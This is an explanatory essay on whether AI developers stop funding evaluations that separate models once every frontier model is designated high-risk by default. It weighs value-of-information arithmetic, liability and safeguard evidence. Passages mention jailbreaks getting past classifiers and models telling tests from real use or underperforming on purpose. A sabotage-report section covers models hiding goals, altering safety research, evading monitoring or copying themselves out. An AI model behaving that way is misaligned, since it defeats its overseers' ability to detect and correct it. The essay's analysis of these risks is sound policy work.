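# Do AI developers stop paying for tests that separate models once every model is treated as high-risk?

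## What it means to treat a model as high-risk by default

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone do large-scale harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons or attacks on computer networks. Many of them publish a safety policy that sets in advance the level of ability at which a model needs special protection. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That year, several developers began to release models under special protection because their tests could not rule out the danger, even though they had not shown that the models needed it. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were treating even small, cheap models this way.

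Treating a model as high-risk by default may weaken the developer's reason to test it. An evaluation that can tell a dangerous model from one that is only suspected of being dangerous is expensive, and the developer would be paying for it after already putting the safeguards in place.

### Thresholds, and what a test can settle

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. To meet CB-2, the higher threshold, it would have to replace the rare experts needed to make novel weapons.

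OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical threshold in each domain. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's summer 2026 models, defines High in biology as meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats, and Critical as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole engineering cycle with no human involved. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, some lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

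These definitions all concern what a malicious person could do with the model in the real world. No developer can test that directly, so testers use proxies. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, so it asks its models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols and compares their scores with scientists' scores. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, comes closer to a direct test.

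Showing that a model lacks a capability (ruling it out) is much harder than showing that it has one (ruling it in). A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers didn't bring out. OpenAI calls its own results "a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or better software around the model could all bring out more. Google adds that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing the risk. The way refusals are scored can also decide whether a model reaches a threshold. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, where the mark to beat is 80%, an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 83.8% if they counted as right ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models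 have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

A high score on a proxy test is limited evidence too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes its multiple-choice questions as covering knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for severe harm. A low score therefore gives some reassurance, so cheap tests like these could clear weak models. They can't show whether a strong model is safe or dangerous.

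At that point, a developer would need a discriminating evaluation, a test whose results differ enough between models above and below a threshold to tell them apart. Suppose one model is below the threshold and another is above it, but nobody knows which is which. On a quiz, the weaker model scores between 78% and 86%, depending on the run, and the stronger between 80% and 88%, so a score of 83% could have come from either. On a long practical task, the weaker model succeeds in 10% to 20% of attempts and the stronger in 60% to 70%, so a single score is enough to identify the model.

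How much a test result changes a developer's estimate depends on how much more likely that result is from a model above the threshold than from one below it. A developer who starts at a 50% probability that the model is above the threshold ends at about 55% if the result is 1.2 times as likely, and at 95% if it is 19 times as likely.

The quiz in this example is a saturated evaluation, meaning that recent models all score near or above the mark, so it no longer separates them. OpenAI suspects that its 80% test is saturated too. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. With refusals counted as correct answers, Terra scored highest of the three at 84.1%, ahead of Sol, but the older GPT-5.5 had scored higher still.

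### What a designation triggers

A precautionary designation means treating a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold when nobody has shown whether it has. The developer then applies the kinds of safeguards it would apply to a model proven to be dangerous.

Anthropic's version in 2025 was the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which has one part for the public product and one for the company's own computers. For the product, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse, and uses the reports to train new classifiers. These measures aim to stop long chains of help towards a weapon, rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic acknowledges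 that the classifiers use some extra computing power and may occasionally block legitimate questions.

The security part protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without any filters. Anthropic lists more than 100 controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company has begun to limit the flow of data out of its systems to make it harder for a thief to move such large files unnoticed.

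OpenAI has similar safeguards for GPT-5.6. It trains the models to refuse harmful requests and scans all conversations with a fast classifier that flags biology and cybersecurity content. A slower reasoning model then reviews the flagged content and can block the answer. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that keep probing, while vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can apply for looser limits. Google will not release a model that has reached a critical level until an internal body accepts a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

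Two models with the same designation need not get the same treatment. OpenAI uses a new kind of filter, which monitors a model's internal activity while it writes, on Sol and Terra but not on Luna. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar gradation on its Transparency Hub. It gave its mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 and small Claude Haiku 5.5 the filters it had used for an earlier large model, Opus 5. It reserved a broader set, which also restricts some dual-use biology research, for the more capable Opus 5.5. The designation therefore sets a minimum, and the developer still has to judge each model's capability to decide how far to exceed it.

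### How the exception became the default

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, set the pattern for treating a model as high-risk by default. Anthropic had concluded that the model before it, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter ASL-3 protections. For Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company could not rule out the kind of help those protections are meant to prevent. Its policy already required the higher standard both for models that reach a threshold and for models that Anthropic has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic presented the protections as provisional, saying it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It also said that acting early would let it develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them.

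OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High anyway.

On 1 August Google DeepMind published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google's policy includes an alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, and added safeguards in the meantime. Six days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the ChatGPT agent wording almost verbatim for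 the main reasoning model of GPT-5. OpenAI did not apply the designation to the family's smaller models.

OpenAI next applied this approach to cybersecurity. In December 2025, it announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High in that domain, before testing whether it did. It later treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking as High.

In 2026 OpenAI extended the High designation to cheaper models. It treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, a first for its Instant line of everyday chat models. In July it gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same two designations, and noted that it had never before designated the smaller, faster models in a family as High in any category. In August, when it gave free ChatGPT users a new default model, it designated the updated Sol and Luna as High again.

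Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October. Haiku is a small model for high-volume work such as summaries, and Anthropic classified it as CB-1 after automated tests alone. By then, new models routinely received a precautionary designation, usually because an earlier model had it, which is what "high-risk by default" means here.

Google has not gone as far. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the August card for one of its cheaper models, concludes "with reasonable confidence" that the model reaches neither of the company's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The judgement was close, because some of the experts who tested the model got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of two attack scenarios, which was enough to trigger an alert. Google still placed the model below the critical level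 because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. It kept safeguards on the model anyway, so the decision affected how the model was classified more than how it was handled.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers its October 2026 flagship, again contains separate assessments against the critical and the tracked level, along with a section on whether the model underperforms on purpose. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also treats each risk separately, with methods and results for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Some developers therefore still assess models case by case rather than treating them as high-risk by default.

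### Designations from findings and designations from doubt

A developer may label a model high-risk because it found that the model reached the threshold, or as a precaution because it is unsure. OpenAI did both with GPT-5.6. In cybersecurity, all three models exceeded the High mark on its internal hacking challenges, and the company states that Terra and Luna, though weaker than Sol, "do reach our High threshold". In biology, the models beat the mark on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated. It concluded that it should treat the models as High "precautionarily", and added that uplift studies in real laboratories might change its mind. Anthropic says it treats Haiku 5.5 "as meeting" CB-1, which is harder to classify. That wording commits the company to the safeguards but leaves open whether the model could help anyone build a weapon.

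Once a developer finds that a model has reached a threshold, further testing at that threshold adds little, and attention moves to the next one. OpenAI had Sol attack widely used, well-defended software and ruled out a Critical rating because Sol did not produce a working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI has since rated a later model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity. It did not repeat the Sol test for Terra and Luna, because if the strongest model in a family is below a threshold, the weaker ones are too. Anthropic used the same reasoning to place Haiku 5.5 below CB-2.

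At the lower threshold, a developer that presumes its big models are above CB-1 or High can't use their results to clear a small one. Somebody has to test the small model itself, with an evaluation that still separates models at that level, and then test its successor too. Successors arrive quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists four generations of Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. Because the filters and weight security are already in place whether or not the model is above the threshold, it is unclear who would still pay to find out, and why.

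## The view that designation removes the reason to test

On one view, no developer will pay for tests that separate models once every model is treated as high-risk. The safeguards stay in place whether a test shows that a designated model is dangerous or is inconclusive. Only a result that clears the model could change what the developer does, and a developer that wouldn't trust such a result, or would save little by acting on it, has no reason to pay for the test. Economists call the expected gain from seeing a result before making a decision the value of information, which is zero when no result would change the decision.

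Nobody seems to have published this argument in full about AI. Anthropic has said that it may omit some costly studies, but it was describing only its own plans. The closest thing to a general argument is a remark in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the system card for Anthropic's September 2026 flagship. (Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable.) The reviewer supposes that Anthropic must nominally keep checking its models for CB-1, but sees "not much point anymore" except for a Haiku model. In cybersecurity, the reviewer suspects that the model has reached a higher tier than Anthropic acknowledges, but calls the disagreement moot because Anthropic is deploying that tier's safeguards anyway. Still, the reviewer doesn't think that presuming a model is dangerous always makes testing pointless. Anthropic left the question of manipulation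 open because its test was saturated, and there the reviewer wants a better test, with danger presumed in the meantime.

### What a test is worth to the developer

Suppose a developer keeps the safeguards unless a test clears the model. Let S be the cost of the safeguards over the model's life, including the computing power they use and the customers they put off. Let L be the loss the developer bears if it wrongly clears a dangerous model. The value of the test is then:

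max(0, P(cleared) × S − P(cleared and dangerous) × L)

The first product is the expected saving from dropping the safeguards when the test clears the model. The second is the expected loss when the test clears a dangerous model. The value can't be negative, because the developer can ignore the result and keep the safeguards. The developer should run the test if the value is greater than the test's cost, c.

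Suppose half of all models like this one are dangerous, and the test clears 80% of the safe ones and 5% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would clear 400 safe ones and 25 dangerous ones, so P(cleared) is 42.5% and P(cleared and dangerous) is 2.5%. If S is $20m and L is $200m, the expected saving is $8.5m and the expected loss is $5m, which makes the test worth $3.5m. If the test costs $2m, the developer should run it.

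That conclusion is fragile, as the table shows. The test and its $2m cost are the same in every row.

| Situation | S | L | Value of the test | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $20m | $200m | $3.5m | Yes |
| A successor replaces the model in a third of the time | $6.7m | $67m | $1.2m | No |
| A wrong clearance costs far more | $20m | $1bn | $0 | No |
| The safeguards already run for other models | near $0 | $200m | $0 | No |

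When a model is short-lived, the developer has less time to save on safeguards, and attackers have less time to misuse the model if it was wrongly cleared. Both S and L shrink, but the test costs as much as before. A slow test has the same problem. If the result in the starting example arrived halfway through the model's life, it would be worth only $1.75m. Anthropic has run into this problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, explains that the company supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory because quick biology tests could no longer settle how risky its models were. The results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

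The larger the potential loss, the stronger the evidence a developer needs before it drops the safeguards. Of the 425 models that the test clears in the example, 25 are dangerous, or about 6%. Dropping the safeguards makes sense only if this share is smaller than S divided by L. That ratio is 10% in the starting example but 2% when L is $1bn, so the developer would then keep the safeguards even after a model passed, and the test would be worth nothing to it. A better test could still be worth buying. If it cleared only 1% of dangerous models instead of 5%, it would be worth about $3.1m even with a $1bn loss.

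The last row probably comes closest to the situation of a large developer in 2026. The company has already paid to build its filters and train its staff, so clearing the next model would save only the running costs. It would save even less on protecting weights, since the same controls would have to stay for all the other models. Other developers were moving into the same position in 2025, when *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* described Google DeepMind as using classifiers too. xAI said it had filters, though the post called its claims dubious.

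### The same reasoning in medicine

Doctors have a formal version of this argument because they too must often decide whether to treat someone before they know what is wrong. Where malaria is common and no test is available, they treat children for malaria based on fever alone. A rapid test gives them another option, but it costs money, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, advises against using the test when its result would not affect the final decision.

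The "test-treatment threshold" is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* illustrates it with two patients in Uganda who may have tuberculosis. Patient A's probability of disease is high enough to justify treatment, but a negative test would lower it so far that the doctor would withhold treatment. Patient B's probability is so high that the doctor would treat even after a negative test, so testing is pointless. In the AI example, the corresponding threshold is 64%. If a larger share of models like this one are dangerous, the test is worth nothing. Including the test's $2m cost lowers the threshold to 56%.

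This threshold depends heavily on how severe the possible harm is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates from a study that asked clinicians what they would do with hypothetical patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis. The threshold for treating without testing was 97% for a stable hospital patient with possible lung tuberculosis and 23% for an unstable one. Missing the disease does so much harm to a very sick patient that doctors need much less certainty before they skip the test, just as a developer does when L is large.

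However, doctors don't always follow the arithmetic. Weighing the harms of tuberculosis against those of the drugs gives a treatment threshold of 2% to 3% probability, but most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues discuss the possibility that physicians mind harm they cause by treating more than harm they allow by not treating. Developers may also depart from the formula. A safety team may want to know what a model can do even if the answer saves no money, and a product team may want to skip a test that would save more than it costs.

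### How the default changes the effect of liability

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about large losses. In its model, firms that deploy AI agents spend more on verification when they would have to pay for failures. When nobody pays for unverified failures, verification budgets collapse towards the minimum. Deploying more agents also raises the incentive to verify, because more can go wrong.

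The disagreement comes from what happens to an untested AI model. The firms in that theoretical model deploy unverified agents without protection, so they rely on checking to avoid the loss. A developer that treats every new AI model as high-risk has already avoided most of the loss. In the invented figures, a developer that would otherwise release the AI model without safeguards faces an expected loss of $100m. Testing it and applying safeguards unless the test clears it reduces the expected cost to $16.5m ($11.5m for safeguards and $5m for dangerous models that the test wrongly clears), so the test is worth $83.5m. A developer that would otherwise apply safeguards to every model faces a cost of $20m, which the same test would also reduce to $16.5m, so to that developer the test is worth $3.5m.

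The comparison favours the safeguards because it rests on the assumption that they stop all the harm. If some attackers get through, L should count only the extra harm that the safeguards would have prevented. The comparison also leaves open whether a sensible developer would have released an untested model without safeguards. Still, the strongest point in favour of the view is that a precautionary default and a test are partly substitutes, so a developer that has adopted the default has less use for the test.

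### The developer pays, and others share the benefit

A result can also be useful to people who didn't pay for it. If a developer shows that a small model can't help a novice make a weapon, rivals with similar models learn something about their own, and governments learn where to concentrate their preparations. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* defines a public good as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. Published test results come close to that. Suppose the test of the short-lived model in the table, worth $1.2m to its developer, were also worth $1m each to two rivals and a government. Its total value would be $4.2m, more than twice its cost, but the developer acting alone would still not run it.

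In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, invited proposals for better capability evaluations, arguing that governments, regulators and society at large need reliable measurements of what AI can do. An outside funder's offer is consistent with developers paying for too few tests to meet everyone else's needs, but it might also reflect a shortage of people who know how to build them.

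In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) study the same problem with ordinary products, where a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product causes. The firm pays only if it expects the extra profit to cover the cost. Buyers also gain, because some buy a product that turns out safer than they had thought and others avoid one that isn't worth the risk, but the firm usually can't charge them for all of this benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and the firm must disclose what it finds, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. A test worth $4m to society would be worth $2m to the firm, which would refuse to pay $3m for it.

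Information about a product's risk is usually worth less to the firm than to society, although Polinsky and Shavell construct an example in which it is worth more. Two assumptions in their model fit AI less well, which suggests that the usual gap would be wider for AI. They assume that each firm makes a different product, so that one firm's findings don't affect the others. They also assume that the people harmed by a product are its buyers, who will pay more if they learn that it is safe. Most victims of a biological weapon would not be customers of the company whose model helped to make it, so customers have less reason to reward the developer for a good result.

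Competition may widen the gap further. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, contrast how valuable it is to know about future dangerous capabilities with how little is spent on testing for them. In their simulations, competition to be first to release models gradually reduces spending on new tests, until the models become too capable for the tests funded early on. In one scenario, the chance of never detecting that a model has crossed the danger threshold rises from just under 10% to 40% when there is less testing just beyond that threshold. These results follow from assumptions about competition, not measurements of what developers did, and the simulations don't include a precautionary default.

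Tsoy (2026) reports a related result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. The company may spend too little on safety because the fees it negotiates don't fully compensate it for the benefit to its customers. Tsoy studies everyday errors, such as bad advice, and spending on safety training, so the result applies to tests for catastrophic risks only by analogy.

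Sharing results can also do harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that dangerous capabilities often accompany general ability, so a company that sees a rival's results may realise it is behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Some of what rivals learn should therefore count against the social value of a test.

### When a bad result costs money

The formula includes no loss from a failed test, since the developer just keeps its safeguards. But the developer may also have to publish the failure or defend it in court. If each failure to clear the model cost $3m in lost customers and legal exposure, the value of the test in the starting example would fall from $3.5m to about $1.8m, less than the test costs.

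A duty to disclose can lead to less testing. Polinsky and Shavell show that firms gather more information when they may keep quiet about bad news. Buyers can't tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never looked, so the silent firm is better off than if it had to disclose. A duty to disclose benefits society only if what buyers learn from it outweighs the value of the tests that firms no longer run. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had a similar concern about AI. They suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk before they have a remedy for it, because companies and others may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

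A developer's incentive to test also depends on how courts assign liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) report in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that earlier work found an uninsured firm gathers the right amount of information under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence rules, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Shavell (1992) concluded in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that the effect of such rules depends on their details, including whether courts consider a firm's decision to stay uninformed or only the care it took. If courts looked only at care, a developer that ran the expected safeguards without testing would face little risk of liability.

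Insurance can weaken the motive further. A company that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous can buy insurance priced for the average risk. Finding out could raise or lower its costs, and a cautious company may prefer not to take that gamble. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that information can then have negative value to the company even when it is free, so such a company would turn down a test that somebody else paid for. How far this applies to AI depends on whether developers can insure against catastrophic misuse at all, and the model also assumes that the company can afford to pay for any damage in full.

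### When testing still pays

The argument is weakest where safeguards are expensive. When Fable 5.1's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can take over. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports Anthropic's finding that Fable then performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so customers don't get the better model for that work. The older model is also easier to trick. Of 29 successful attacks in a test of web browsing, 21 worked against the fallback and not against Fable. If costs like these raised S from $20m to $40m in the example, the test would be worth $12m.

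A costly safeguard gives the developer a reason to test a model only if the model has a reasonable chance of passing, and small models are more likely to have that chance. If 10% of the models in the example were dangerous, the test would be worth $13.5m. This supports the reviewer's exception for Haiku. But Anthropic classified Haiku 5.5 as CB-1 after automated tests alone, so it may have expected to save little by clearing the model, or thought a convincing test would cost too much.

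A developer can also spread the cost of a test over several models. Realistic cybersecurity tests may need "zero-days", software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) puts the price of a single one at $50,000 to $100,000. A test with 20 of them would cost $1m to $2m before anyone ran it. If a $2m test worked for three successive models, it would cost about $0.7m for each, and testing even the short-lived model in the table would pay. The result can also help the company in other ways, such as deciding which requests the filters should block. A developer can spread the cost this way only while the test still separates the models, and a study with human participants is harder to reuse because much of it has to be repeated for each model.

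Finally, it may still be unclear whether a model meets the next threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Testing for CB-2 still has value because the result could change what the company does. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the successor model, agrees that the model probably remains below CB-2 and notes that Anthropic's testing concentrates on that question because the company already presumes CB-1. The assessors still found the testing limited. It may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and the assessors knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May.

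Testing for the next threshold up helps only while the developer waits for a result before strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic deployed heavy biological safeguards on Mythos 5.1 because it wasn't fully confident that the model was below CB-2. Each CB-2 protection a company applies in advance leaves less for a CB-2 test to change.

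## The view that designation frees effort for safeguards

A developer that drops an expensive test can spend the money and staff time on safeguards instead. Even someone who accepts that treating every model as high-risk weakens the motive to test can defend the practice by arguing that safeguards are a better use of those resources. The case for this view rests mostly on what Anthropic has written about its own experience.

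The reasoning starts from a distinction in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 post by Stein-Perlman, a blogger who tracks AI companies' safety practices. A developer can show that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all come to rely on safeguards for their best models. Stein-Perlman had already argued that the companies' test results didn't support their earlier claims that models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, so they may have given up little by making the change.

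If a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a capability, better safeguards may achieve more than further testing. The invented model in the earlier example has a 50% chance of being dangerous and would cause a $200m loss if dangerous and unprotected. Suppose its filters fail to prevent the harm 10% of the time. The expected loss is then 50% × 10% × $200m, or $10m. A $2m test would not reduce this if the developer would keep the same filters whatever the result. Spending the $2m on halving the filters' failure rate would cut the expected loss to $5m. The case for testing is weaker still when it involves laboratory trials that take months and end inconclusively.

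### What Anthropic credits its policy with

In the post introducing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the policy had put pressure on its own staff, as the company had hoped, by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. To meet the ASL-3 Standard, it developed more accurate classifiers, and it implemented the whole standard without waiting for other companies and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Elsewhere, Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

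This is good evidence that a firm requirement gets safeguards built, but weaker evidence that skipping tests helps to build them. Anthropic let hundreds of outsiders attack early versions of the classifiers before it released Opus 4, so much of the work took place while the company was still testing each model to see whether it needed the protection.

The default might also lead companies to report the remaining tests more honestly. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, relays the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds. Such a declaration would have obliged the company to adopt very costly measures or even to pause. Where the safeguards are already running, reporting a worrying result has much less serious consequences for the company.

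That benefit depends on the safeguards being available. Anthropic warns that its experience with ASL-3 may not carry over to higher levels, and cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute. RAND describes the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A developer can't adopt that level of protection as a precaution, so it still needs to know how close its models are to requiring it.

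### Sabotage reports

Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to a different danger, sabotage. A model that a company uses for its own work might tamper with the company's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic's policy required a written argument about such risks once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

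Anthropic had piloted the format the year before. It gave an unredacted report to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked both to comment on what it had left out of the public version (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 first addresses whether the model has dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. Anthropic argues that its training methods are unlikely to produce such goals, and says it found none when it ran simulated scenarios, examined the model's internal workings and monitored early use. The report then describes Anthropic's monitoring and security, and examines eight ways sabotage could happen, from deliberately poor work on safety research to the model copying itself out of the company's systems. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

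Outsiders can examine more in an argument like this than in a ruling that a model is above or below a line. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts needed more analysis. METR (2026) also reviewed the revised version that Anthropic later sent. The conclusion can also change by degrees. By September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low rather than very low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

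However, sabotage reports still depend on capability tests. Two of Anthropic's four main claims about Opus 4.6 concern the limits of its abilities. One is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the people assessing it. The other is that it would struggle to do serious damage under monitoring, because it has limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace and to carry out complex long-term plans. Both claims get weaker as models improve, so Anthropic has to keep measuring those abilities to know whether the argument still holds, even if it stops asking whether the model has reached a threshold.

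### OpenAI's refusal figures

OpenAI's safeguards improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests where someone tries to trick the model into giving disallowed help with cyberattacks, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. These figures appear to cover only the models' own refusals, not OpenAI's separate filters, so the complete system should block more.

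A refusal rate is hard to convert into a level of risk, partly because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. At Sol's rate, the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can ban an account that keeps trying. The rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers that got through were.

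The improvement came during a period of heavy capability testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts assess Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Because of these results, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and strengthened its safeguards, delaying parts of the model's development and release while it did so. A company of OpenAI's size may be able to pay for both testing and safeguards, in which case cutting one wouldn't necessarily help the other.

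### Whether effort can move from tests to safeguards

Developers can easily move money from testing to safeguards. The $2m price of the hypothetical test would cover about 44 top awards in Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks. Anthropic raised the top award from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026, and the programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month.

Moving people is harder, because a biologist who designs laboratory trials can't take over the engineering of a filter, and cancelling a trial doesn't give the engineers more time. But building filters also takes some biological expertise, to decide which information to block and to judge whether a leaked answer would be useful. Anthropic consulted the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte about which routes to a weapon its safeguards should obstruct, and both also worked on its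 capability tests. The overlap is probably greater in cybersecurity, since a specialist who can tell whether a model's attack works can also tell whether a jailbreak produced anything dangerous.

No developer seems to have published budgets or staff numbers that would show effort moving from these tests to safeguards. The closest evidence is a May 2026 note in which Anthropic explains that it postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for a broader effort to improve its defences. This shows that such trade-offs are real, but Anthropic was choosing between two kinds of safeguard.

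In February 2026, Anthropic said that it reserved its costly uplift trials for models below the frontier, because those models needed a more thorough assessment to determine which safeguards to apply. This suggests that at least some of the effort saved on the largest models may go into testing smaller ones rather than into safeguards. However, Anthropic did not follow this approach for Haiku 5.5.

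### How good the evidence for the safeguards is

Moving effort to safeguards helps only if the safeguards work, and in August 2025 Stein-Perlman found limited public evidence that they did. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sensible plans and decent evidence that their filters were robust, but not with a complete argument that their models were safe. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. xAI had not explained what its filters were, and its model answered direct questions about making a known chemical weapon. Stein-Perlman allowed that xAI might have kept the filters narrow on purpose.

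The evidence on theft was even weaker. Just before Anthropic had to meet its own security standard, it changed the standard to exclude many insiders with access to the systems that handle model weights. Stein-Perlman suspected it couldn't have met the old version. The post also treats misuse through a company's product as a smaller problem than stolen weights or misaligned models. If that is right, a developer could spend all its savings on better filters and still neglect the larger dangers.

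The most detailed evidence from that period is in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic had invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind its filters. It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a field. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic pointed out that its product used different filters. These were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat, but they blocked 99.7% of the attempts in an automated test of known tricks.

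Anthropic expected attackers to get past the filters sometimes. It predicted that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, and planned to fix each one quickly. In one experiment, it used older attacks to generate new training data, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But on one set of biology questions, wrongly blocked answers rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

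Developers have published more since then, but progress has been uneven. Anthropic now generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying significant changes to its filters. It has given less priority to offline monitoring, a slower check for jailbreaks that the live filters missed, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. In cybersecurity, it has listed which harms the filters on Claude Fable 5 are and aren't designed to prevent, and drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi complains that the report's discussion of filters mostly repeats earlier ones. Thezvi also observes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. An attacker with similar skill might therefore find weaknesses that Anthropic's own searches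 would miss.

### What a successful attacker would gain

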